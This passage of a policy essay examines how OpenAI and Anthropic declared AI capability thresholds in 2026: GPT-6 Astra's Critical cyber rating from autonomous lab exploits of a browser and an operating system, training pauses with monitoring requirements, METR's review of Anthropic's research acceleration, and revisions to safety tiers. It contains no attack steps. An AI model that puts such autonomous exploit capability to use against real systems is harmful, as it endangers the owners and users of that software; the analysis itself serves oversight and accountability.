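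| CyScenarioBench, also run by Irregular | Complete 10 long attack scenarios at least once | 9 | 6 |

The gap between the models is large on every test, but a gap doesn't show where the Critical threshold lies. For most of its biology tests, OpenAI gives an indicative score that would count as worrying, often based on how well human experts do, but its account of the cyber tests gives no such score. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber* reports results from ExploitGym, another test of turning known flaws into exploits. GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialist model rated High, scored 32.1%, Astra scored 42.4%, and GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rated Critical in November, scored 48.5%. An outsider couldn't tell from these scores that the line belongs between 32% and 42%.

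### Tests on real software

The designation therefore depends mostly on a different kind of test. In a lab, OpenAI's security experts had Astra work on widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra got the source code, common research tools, web access and an opening instruction that stated the goal, and it could run up to 64 copies of itself as assistants. The experts supervised for safety and checked the results. They were not allowed to give the model ideas or steer its research, because human researchers usually do both when they work with AI, and OpenAI wanted to know what the model could do without that help.

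Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that they had given it a build without some of the protections in the public release. They asked it to adapt its work to the public release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system within 12 hours. It used previously unknown flaws in both cases.

These tests closely match the first condition. The software was real and hardened, the flaws were new, the exploits worked, and the people stayed out of the research. The experts intervened once, to tell Astra it had the wrong build, but this corrected a setup mistake and did not help with the security problem. The main weakness is that OpenAI's employees chose the targets, ran the tests and judged the results.

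Irregular's results are more mixed. In its tests, Astra found unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, including one that would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used database system. But OpenAI also reports that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, the kind the definition is about, and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have allowed less time or computing power than OpenAI's experts did, or defined "fully hardened" more strictly. The system card doesn't give enough detail to tell, and this question matters more than any of the benchmark scores.

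### Whether two systems are "many"

The definition requires success in many hardened critical systems, and the public account of the expert tests describes only one browser and one operating system. Irregular's tests add phones and databases, but Irregular says these weren't fully hardened. If the definition is taken literally, OpenAI hasn't published enough to show that the model meets the first condition.

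Let q be the share of hardened critical systems that Astra could break on its own. If OpenAI picked two such systems at random and tried only those, the chance of Astra breaking both would be q². For q = 22% that is just under 5%, so two successes out of two would make a share below 22% unlikely. They would still be quite compatible with a share of one half, which would produce the same result a quarter of the time.

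OpenAI wrote that the targets included a browser and an operating system, so there may have been others. If its experts had tried ten systems and described only the two that Astra broke, the evidence would be much weaker, because a model able to break just 22% of such systems would break at least two out of ten about 68% of the time. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing the number of systems it tried, which would not help attackers.

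The targets, browsers and operating systems, are among the most heavily defended software in general use, so a model that can break them would probably do well against many less protected programs. But Astra had the source code in these tests, and the owners of a bank's payment system or a power station's controls don't usually publish theirs. On SRE-Bench, Astra could work out nearly all the programs without source code, which makes this difference less important, but understanding a program is only part of breaking it.

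OpenAI's published evidence covers two systems and its claim covers "many," so outsiders have to trust the company on the breadth of the claim. This gap isn't evidence that Astra falls short. OpenAI withheld product names and technical details to protect systems that were still unpatched, and it may have seen more than it published. It also had good reason not to wait for more examples. By the logic of p*, a developer that has watched a model take over a current browser without help should apply the stricter safeguards well before proving that the model can do the same everywhere.

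### Flaws that a third party can confirm

Astra's test scores are hard for outsiders to check, because OpenAI ran most of the tests on its own equipment and built some of them itself. But when Astra finds a flaw in someone else's software, the software's maintainers can check it. They receive a private report, try to reproduce the problem, judge how serious it is and write a fix. They usually then publish a note with an entry in the CVE list, a public catalog of software flaws, and credit whoever reported it. The maintainers have no reason to flatter an AI company, and a flaw they had missed is unlikely to have been in the model's training data.

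OpenAI stated that it had reported Astra's findings to the maintainers. As of early November 2026, no maintainer appears to have publicly confirmed a flaw credited to Astra, and because OpenAI withheld the product names, outsiders don't know whose announcements to check. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the September release notes for Chrome, credits "OpenAI Codex Security" with a high-severity flaw reported on August 9. The date fits Astra's testing period, but the credit goes to a team at OpenAI and names no model, so it doesn't confirm the Astra claims.

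Maintainers have confirmed findings by two related models. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two unknown flaws in V8, and Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that Google fixed the issue and gave it a CVE number. The Hacker News (2026) dates the fix to mid-July. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber, released to selected customers on November 5, found 81 new flaws in Firefox that Mozilla classed as high severity, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. Playtech's *OpenAI a creat un AI atât de periculos* (2026) adds that Mozilla's October 27 security bulletin credits OpenAI researchers with finding several of the flaws it fixed.

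These cases make the claims about Astra more believable, since they show that OpenAI's models find real flaws. They don't help distinguish High from Critical, because GPT-5.6-Cyber was rated High and its finding was confirmed too. The two tiers differ mainly in how much the model does without people. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber as a tool, whereas the experts who tested Astra were supposed not to intervene. A maintainer who receives a report can confirm that the flaw is real and serious, but not whether a human helped find it. Outside confirmation is therefore strongest for the part of the definition that was already fairly believable, and readers have only OpenAI's word for the model's autonomy unless an outsider watches the test.

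Large counts of flaws also deserve some caution, because a headline could use any of several very different numbers. Playtech reports that OpenAI's automated system, built around GPT-6 Cyber, flagged 2,308 possible problems in the core of the Linux operating system. Tests reproduced 1,724 of them, and the system built working exploits for 948. According to NDTV, OpenAI had disclosed 304 findings that it considered critical.

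Maintainers also need time to deal with reports. TechSpot (2026) reported that Linux kernel maintainers now receive five to ten security reports a day, up from two or three a week two years earlier, and that Linus Torvalds, the project's leader, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable". Most of the documented flaws are low priority or affect obsolete parts. Given this workload, two months without a public confirmation is weak evidence against OpenAI's account, though the evidence will grow stronger the longer confirmation is missing. OpenAI named the CVE entry for the GPT-5.6-Cyber flaw within about a month of Google's fix, and it could do the same for Astra's findings once they are patched.

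### What OpenAI stopped and restarted

OpenAI's August announcements described several pauses with different causes and lengths, but press reports tended to treat them as one. Most of the pauses concerned reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results on tasks.

| What OpenAI stopped | From when | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Use of its strongest models in research systems, for runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Right after the July incident at Hugging Face | OpenAI reviewed each job and restarted them one at a time |
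| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, including some Astra training | After the same incident, for two weeks | Smaller-scale work resumed under stricter controls |
| Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules | August 7 | Many jobs were still stopped on August 18 |
| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Before August 18; no start date published | Restarted on August 28 |
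| Some smaller experimental runs | No date published | Still on hold on September 1 |

The two-week pause is mentioned most often, but readers can learn the least about Astra from it. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) linked it to the Hugging Face break-in, as OpenAI did on September 1, and Astra had no part in that incident. OpenAI would probably have paused even if Astra had been an ordinary model. The August 7 finding led to narrower steps. OpenAI stopped Astra work that didn't meet its new rules and began requiring monitoring for every use of Astra with tools, not just for training and evaluation. It estimated that its monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored, and this demand continues after the pauses end.

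Outsiders cannot calculate how long OpenAI delayed Astra's release, because the company had not published a planned date. The model came out 27 days after the first statement, made on August 7, so at most 27 days of the delay came after that statement.

OpenAI's confirmation that a model met the Critical level did not signal that the company was about to slow down, though readers might expect a stronger statement to bring stronger restraint. OpenAI had announced pauses earlier, when it could not rule out that level. By the time it confirmed the level, it had restarted its largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra, and it began the release two days after the confirmation. This is consistent with a framework that permits development and release once safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI had spent August building them. The company paused training of its most powerful models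 again in late September because of a series of incidents with AI agents, according to The Insider, which also reports that training resumed in October with stronger protections and with the models cut off from the internet.

### Why the question took only 25 days

Developers can confirm cybersecurity capabilities quickly partly because they can test them directly. To learn whether a model can break a browser, a company can give it a copy of the browser in an isolated lab and get a clear answer in a day or two. Nobody is at risk if the isolation holds. Biology has no equivalent test. Fourteen months after its first precautionary designation in biology, OpenAI was still treating a new model, Astra, as High only as a precaution. Astra passed the indicative score on three of four tests, but OpenAI thought two of those might have become too easy to be informative, and wrote that laboratory studies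 with people might change its conclusion. When a developer says it "cannot rule out" a capability, it may therefore settle the question within weeks or never.

The reason a developer gives for its uncertainty is also informative. On August 7, OpenAI cited "strong enough performance" in its preliminary evaluations and expert judgment, not tests that had become too easy. It had also stopped some of its own work because of a few days' results. Readers then had grounds to think a crossing fairly likely, more so than if OpenAI had reported only that its tests were too easy.

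As far as the public record shows, the main change between August 7 and September 1 was in what OpenAI knew. Astra could probably do much the same things on both dates. A security team that waited for the word "meets" before preparing, or whose written trigger was a formal Critical designation, would have had only two of the 27 days between the first warning and the release.

One case can't establish how often "cannot rule out" turns into "meets". The tests on Astra gave outsiders one clear confirmation, in the field where testing is easiest. If the tests had come out the other way, OpenAI could easily have announced that Astra was High after all, and outsiders would have an example of a false alarm instead. It would be a mistake to assume the same rate for biology or automated research, where a day or two of lab testing can't give the answer.

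## Announcements based on expected progress, and decisions not to announce

No direct test can show whether AI has doubled the speed of a company's research, because nobody can rerun the same year without the AI. Anthropic's framework therefore lets the company act on a forecast, which it did in November 2026. In the months before, Anthropic had held that it was still below the threshold. Those decisions not to announce are unusually easy to examine because METR was looking at the company's internal data at the same time.

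### Two ways to meet the automated-research threshold

Zinner describes two ways to meet the threshold in version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

Anthropic doesn't think it is close to this. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that, by an index Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" about a quarter of Anthropic's research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading meant that Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while people oversaw it. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area that Anthropic measured. According to Mowshowitz's review of the Claude Mythos 5.2 system card, METR tested an early version of the model and thought it unlikely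 that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research.

The second way, a doubling of the pace of progress over a baseline rate, is the one that mattered in November. The policy also requires that automation, as opposed to more staff or computing power, plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

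The choice of baseline is open to dispute. An earlier version of the policy used the rate of progress from 2018–2024. Anthropic now compares its pace with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and also with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. The expected pace has to be estimated because it can't be observed, and the fastest past pace depends on which period the company picks. If models are improving 1.9 times as fast as in one past period, but progress was 20% faster in another period without much AI help, the ratio falls to about 1.6 when the faster period is the baseline.

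Doubling progress is also much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. Suppose a project's time is split equally between writing code and waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or about 54%, of its old time, so it runs only about 1.85 times as fast. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with the company's best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because individual gains don't add up to the same gain for a company.

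The policy applies the second route when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling. Including expectations makes sense because a doubling takes time to detect. Researchers have to find an improvement, the company has to train and test a model with it, and a new trend stands out from the noise only after several models. Suppose all this takes six months and the pace has already doubled. By the time the company can see the doubling, it has made a year's worth of progress at the old rate, and any safeguards that depend on seeing it are six months late.

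### What Anthropic said, and when

| Date in 2026 | Where it appeared | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Risk report, covering the period to July 15 | AI is speeding up progress "by less than a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | First public filing for the sale of shares | Anthropic may not identify a significant acceleration until after it has happened |
| November 2 | First amendment to the filing | This has already happened in the past; Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
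| November 5 | Two METR reports | Progress in October at about twice the earlier rate; a factor of 1.97 implied by the private version of the August report |
| November 9 | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment to the filing | Anthropic has met the threshold, judging by what it expects |
| November 30 | Announcement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | A delay to the next model and a waiting period for using new ones in research |

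The August statement was accurate but did not reveal how close the speedup was to twofold. According to Benzinga's summary, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR had the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. Outsiders could not tell from "less than a factor of 2" whether the speedup was closer to 1.97 or 1.1. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's judgment that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

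METR, which had also reviewed the February report (METR 2026, published in May), cautiously called it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. The people with the best access were therefore divided, and even a comfortable majority would be weak grounds for telling the public that the threshold had not been crossed.

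The expectation clause makes the August decision harder to defend. A company that calculates 1.97, and whose models are improving faster each quarter, would ordinarily expect to reach 2 soon. Anthropic's best defense probably rests on the conditions about causes. In August it was fairly confident that the acceleration of 2025 came from factors other than AI, although it also called its models a key factor in the faster trends continuing through mid-July. If much of the 1.97 came from factors other than AI, a doubling might not have counted, and it might not have lasted. Readers of the public report could not have weighed this, because they didn't have the 1.97 figure.

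In October, Anthropic warned investors in its share-sale filings that AI-assisted research could push capabilities ahead of its safety measures, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*. A week later, it added an admission that it had failed to identify a past acceleration until after it happened.

It isn't clear what prompted the change. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* compares successive versions of the company's filings and cautions that a revision may result from questions from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, new business developments, or management's choices. By November 2, METR had also finished its work inside the company, and Anthropic would have had a good idea of what to expect.

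### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's second report of November 5 is the more important one because it covers the period after July. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 to find out whether the company's progress had accelerated, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether some shortage would soon slow progress down. According to a METR summary quoted in Mowshowitz's commentary on the report, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power used in training, past gains in the efficiency of training methods, staff surveys, spending on AI agents, internal forecasts, and about 15 interviews. Two Anthropic researchers who specialize in measuring acceleration met often with METR's team. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

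The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR found that this number rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR also describes this result as Anthropic making as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

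The value 2 is well inside that interval. If the error is normally distributed on a log scale, the chance that the true figure is at least 2 is about 40%. The interval covers only statistical error in the trend. METR also allowed for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing, and judged overall that the figure is likely around 2 and that anything from 1.3 to 3 would not be surprising.

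METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from the use of AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72, so AI by itself would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. The policy, as Zinner describes it, requires only that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and 80% is surely substantial. If AI alone had to double the pace, Anthropic would still be some way off.

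The estimate may be too high or too low. The index relies on tasks with easily verified answers, which AI tends to learn fastest, so it may overstate general progress. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better by comparison. On the other hand, automating more research tasks could speed progress up again, and METR found no convincing evidence that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would prevent this in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in that conclusion and had changed its mind about such shortages several times during the project.

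METR's staff do not seem to have been looking for this result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little. He thought anyone who changed theirs a great deal had been mistaken beforehand, since Anthropic had already put the figure at 1.5 or more in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5.

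### The models behind the numbers

Much of the acceleration shows up only in models the public has never used. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, under the codenames Anthropic gave METR. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in its August risk report and, according to Constantin, had no plans to release it. Mowshowitz identifies Mythos 5.2 as a variant of Model 3 and writes that the early version METR tested was stronger at AI research than the released version.

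Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes the trend line steeper. The data then no longer fit one large jump, with the first Mythos model, followed by improvement at the old rate, though someone working only from released models could reasonably have concluded that. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model. METR got a higher figure because it had data from newer models that weren't out yet.

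A system card can truthfully place a newly released model below a threshold while the developer's staff are already working with a stronger one. When Anthropic published its judgment on Mythos 5.2 on November 9, Model 4 had already finished training, and its scores were part of the evidence that progress had sped up. The card included index results for an unnamed internal model, which Mowshowitz presumes is Model 4, but the card's conclusion on the threshold was about Mythos 5.2.

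### What Anthropic withheld

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible shortages and the forecasts for future models. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk, but it acknowledged that the public must rely on METR's judgment more than it considers ideal.

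Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions on the day the reports came out. He acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up in Anthropic's research would expose commercially sensitive information and show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR worries about. He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that is hard to pin down. He also promised a report within weeks on the company's pace and where it stood against its policy.

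His argument is strong for training methods but much weaker for the forecasts. A rival could do little with the bare statement that Anthropic expects to progress at, say, 2.3 times the baseline by next spring, but an outsider trying to understand the November 10 determination needs a number like that more than anything else.

### Below the threshold on Monday, above it on Tuesday

Anthropic estimated in the Mythos 5.2 system card that its rate of progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. Of its 100 fits of the trend, 32 gave a rate at least twice the earlier one. The company concluded that its use of the model did not double the pace of its research. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold. The previous version of the filing had said that the company had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, and the new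 version left that sentence out.

Zinner's contrast between a model and a company is correct, but it doesn't fully explain how both statements can be true, because Anthropic's conclusion in the system card was also about its overall pace of research. The difference is that Anthropic stated on November 9 that it did not observe a doubling with Mythos 5.2, and on November 10 that it expected one. The policy covers both observed and expected doublings, so a company can be below the threshold by what it has observed and above it by what it expects, on the same day and with the same data.

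So the two statements are consistent, but that doesn't mean the system card gave readers a fair picture. Anthropic had warned a week earlier that it might imminently meet its automated-research threshold, and it said in the card that it planned "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration". A careful reader could have connected the warning and the plan. But anyone who went to the card to find out whether Anthropic had reached the threshold would have concluded that it had not, and would have been wrong within a day.

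Mowshowitz goes further and thinks Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on observation. He argues that if the threshold is 2 and almost a third of the company's own fits reach it, Anthropic can't rule out that it has crossed, and its policy requires it to treat Mythos 5.2 accordingly. He also thinks it plausible that Anthropic deliberately weakened the model's research abilities to keep the figure under 2. His only evidence is that the early version was stronger, but developers have many ordinary reasons to release a different version from the one they first tested.

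Mowshowitz's main argument depends on who has the burden of proof. The rule that put Claude Opus 4 in the higher tier in May 2025 required Anthropic to show that a model was well short of the threshold, so a chance of about a third that a model had crossed it would easily have been enough to put it in that tier. Under the "observe or expect" test, a best estimate of 1.88 isn't an observation of 2, and a company that thinks a crossing is 32% likely doesn't expect that it has happened. Mowshowitz is applying the stricter 2025 standard. There is a good case that companies should do the same, which would be a reason to strengthen the policy, but it doesn't show that Anthropic broke it.

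Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher describing her colleagues' investigation, also thought the threshold looked already crossed. The researchers who leaned the other way were answering a question about July 15, while she was reading a report about October. By then there were two more models, and METR's best estimate was around 2.

### How late, and how hard to find

How strong the complaint about lateness is depends on when the crossing happened. If it happened in mid-July, Anthropic announced it almost four months later, and at double speed that is about eight months of progress at the old rate. If it happened in October, the delay was a few weeks. If it hasn't happened yet and Anthropic is only forecasting it, the announcement was early, which is the purpose of the expectation clause. METR's evidence makes October somewhat more likely than July, and leaves it quite possible that the crossing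 hasn't happened yet.

The complaint about where Anthropic put the announcement is stronger. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, where the latest dated entry was the August risk report. Anthropic stated the determination in one sentence of an amendment that most people were reading for other reasons. The same amendment set the price range at $70 to $78 a share, in an offering of up to $64.4 billion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). When Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in 2025, it published a post and a report explaining why. An organization that planned to act when Anthropic declared this threshold met would have missed the declaration if it watched only the pages where Anthropic usually publishes such things.

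Anthropic explains in the filing why it didn't wait to make the determination. Much of its evidence comes from indicators that lag behind events, it has missed an acceleration before, and its policy tells it to act on expectations. This explanation is sensible, but it doesn't address why investors learned first. A company selling shares has a legal duty to disclose material risks to investors. Anthropic also has business reasons to discuss faster research with them, since Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI that improves AI as the core of its business plan. Neither the duty nor the business reasons would have prevented Anthropic from posting the determination on its policy page the same afternoon.

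The bigger weakness is that outsiders can't check an expected designation the way they can check a demonstrated one. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when, so it will be hard to prove the forecast wrong whatever happens in 2027. If the company had given a figure and a date, such as a pace of at least 2 by the end of March, readers could later have checked the forecast and learned how much to trust the next one.

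### The measures of November 30

Anthropic's policy includes several plans linked to the threshold. The company intends to record all critical AI development work and use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behavior by people and AI systems, a state it calls "eyes on everything". It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of whether its models behave as intended, and internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". On November 10 it told investors that it was still evaluating the implications of meeting the threshold.

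Twenty days later, Amodei announced two measures, according to Business Standard. Anthropic would delay pre-training of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It would also try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before its researchers used that model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei explained that Anthropic would use the extra weeks to make the model more secure and better aligned, meaning more reliable at doing what its developers intend. He said the decision was proactive and that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it. He called the waiting period an initial measure to slow the process by which AI systems help build their successors.

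The designation may not have prompted these measures, though their subject matter and timing fit. Business Standard's account doesn't mention the determination, and Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September 12, before Anthropic announced that it had met any threshold. The measures could have followed from his essay alone. An outsider should credit Anthropic with the restraint without assuming that the threshold produced it, or that the next company to cross a similar threshold will do the same.

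The effect is probably modest. Suppose a new model would raise Anthropic's pace from 1.9 to 2.1 times the baseline. Holding it back from research for two weeks loses 0.2 × 14 days, or a little under three days of progress at the baseline rate, because staff keep using the previous model in the meantime. The main benefit is that people get two weeks to examine the model before it starts to shape the next one. The six-week delay could lose more, up to 12 weeks of baseline-rate progress if all other work stopped too, but it won't stop, because researchers can keep improving their methods and training existing models further while they wait.

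Still, Anthropic took these steps alone. On Mowshowitz's reading, its October filing had told investors that, beyond bringing in embedded evaluators, it would slow down only together with the rest of the industry. A company that delays its next model in the month it sells shares is giving something up, even if only a few weeks. Outsiders will probably be able to see roughly when the next model appears, but they won't be able to check whether researchers kept away from a new model for 14 days unless someone independent is inside the company to watch.

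## Why the same tier can mean different things

Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5.2 below its automated-research threshold in November 2026, but under the stricter burden of proof in its 2025 rules, it would probably have had to place the model above the threshold. Two announcements made a year apart may therefore reflect different rules. Comparing announcements from different companies is even harder because each company writes its own definitions.

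### How the developers rewrote their tiers

| When | Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic | A duty to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 | ASL levels name sets of safeguards, with no duty to define the next set in advance |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Four levels, from Low to Critical; no release if a model still scored High with its safeguards on | Two levels, High and Critical; a High model can go out with sufficient safeguards |
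| May 2025 | Anthropic | ASL-3 security had to stop a wider range of insiders | Sophisticated insiders fall outside the standard |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Training halts if adequate safeguards aren't ready | No automatic halt |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Levels only | A lower Tracked Capability Level as well |
| During 2026 | Anthropic | Automated research: two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year | Twice the pace expected without much help from AI, compared also with the fastest past pace |

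The longest dispute is over Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4. In the first version of its policy, in September 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", so that it would not reach one level without knowing what the next looked like. In May 2025, on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that the company was using ASL-3 protections without having publicly defined ASL-4. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 version was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

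Anthropic later added that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete replied that the 2023 promise had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests to detect when the company was getting close to those thresholds, and that the new policy had no such detailed tests. This is the more important omission, because a company that hasn't chosen its warning tests before it trains a model will choose them when it already has some idea of how the model will do.

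A reader of the article defended Anthropic by arguing that the company had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 as a precaution, without determining that the model had crossed the threshold, so perhaps it had not yet "reached" ASL-3 in the sense of the promise. The argument is literal but hard to refute. Anthropic never published a finding on whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so nobody could say when a promise tied to the crossing came due. This uncertainty is a side effect of precautionary designations.

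Eight days before that release, on May 14, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by sophisticated insiders. Another reader of the article called this a weakening and said Anthropic had done it quietly. No model had carried the ASL-3 label before the change, but anyone who had read the policy in April would have expected the label to mean stronger security than it did.

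OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework changed the meaning of "High". Under the first version, OpenAI scored a model both without its safeguards and with them, and could release it only if the second score was Medium or lower. Since the revision, the label has described only what the model can do, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. It released ChatGPT agent as High in July 2025. Under the old rules, a High score with safeguards would have barred release. Anyone comparing a 2024 system card with a 2025 one needs to know about this change. The revision also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly.

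Anthropic's February 2026 policy rewrite had the largest effect on what a tier commits a developer to. Before then, at least on paper, a company that reached a tier without adequate safeguards had to stop. Anthropic blamed inconclusive tests for the change and was unwilling to take the most demanding steps alone. Outsiders can now learn from a threshold announcement which protections Anthropic plans to apply, but they can no longer infer that training would stop without them.

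Anthropic's biology thresholds changed in scope too. The 2025 threshold for novices covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while CB-1 covers only chemical and biological ones. The 2025 policy also had a higher threshold for substantial help to state weapons programs with moderate resources, while the higher threshold in the 2026 policy, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. A model that greatly sped up a state's production of a known agent could meet the 2025 threshold but not CB-2.

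### Whether thresholds move when models get close

Critics charge that developers loosen a threshold when a model is about to reach it, and the timing of two changes at Anthropic is consistent with that. Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard a week before first applying it, and changed the baseline for automated research in the year when its measurements were approaching a doubling. Obsolete asked what a commitment is worth if the company can withdraw it without public scrutiny, a description Anthropic's spokesperson objected to. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose each change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to hold the company to its mission. The main list of versions on Anthropic's website did not mention the removal of the ASL-4 promise, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page did.

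If a company revises a threshold's definition just as a model approaches it, the timing alone is weak evidence of bad faith, because an honest company would also revise its definitions late. Nobody has to measure against a phrase such as "the 2018–2024 rate of progress" until a model is near the threshold, so the wording causes no trouble before then. It is more informative to ask whether the changes all go in one direction and whether any of them altered a decision.

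The critics have a good case about the direction of the changes, since Google DeepMind's new lower level is the only one in the table that clearly requires more of a developer. The evidence on whether the changes affected decisions is mixed. Anthropic's revision of its 2023 promise removed a real obligation, because the company would otherwise have had to publish warning tests for ASL-4 or argue that it had not reached ASL-3. The new research baseline can make a doubling harder to reach, but Anthropic still declared the threshold met in November, so the change at most delayed the declaration.

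A threshold can also be so vague that nobody can tell whether it has moved. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 after an exercise in which 32 participants worked with the model for up to 16 hours on a scenario about either viruses that infect bacteria or rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the resulting reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 27 participants thought they could not have finished in the time allowed without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged how novel its ideas were.

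Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without a set threshold, a company can see the number nearly double from one model to the next and reach the same conclusion each time, and an outsider can't tell whether the company is being patient or is reluctant to change its conclusion.

### Critical at OpenAI, below the higher tier at Anthropic

In September OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in its top cyber tier. In November Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, a newer model, had not reached the higher of its own cyber tiers. Much of the difference comes from how the two companies define their tiers, so these decisions alone don't show that Astra is the more dangerous model.

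A model meets OpenAI's definition of Critical if it can either break many hardened systems without help or carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish. Anthropic's higher tier, as Mowshowitz quotes it, requires a model that can "conduct cyber operations completely and autonomously", develops new offensive capabilities, and shows "adaptive persistence", which presumably means keeping its access to a network while defenders try to remove it. Anthropic's tier is close to OpenAI's second criterion with an extra condition, and it has no equivalent of the first.

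OpenAI's best evidence on Astra is that the model broke the browser and the operating system in a lab, which concerns the first route. Someone attacking a company also has to find a way in, move through the network, avoid detection and keep access. Astra's success in most of Irregular's long attack scenarios is some evidence of these skills, but the scenarios were simulated and allowed several attempts, so they set a lower bar than Anthropic's wording does. On the published evidence, Astra could be Critical by OpenAI's definition and still fall short of Anthropic's tier.

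The models may differ as well, though the available scores suggest that the gap is small. On ExploitGym, Mythos 5.2 solved 341 of 869 tasks, or 39.2%, while Astra scored 42.4%. The two companies probably ran the test differently, because no whole number of tasks out of 869 comes to 42.4%. OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different set of tasks. The three-point gap is therefore weak evidence of a difference between the models. ExploitBench can't separate them either, because both score at or near the maximum.

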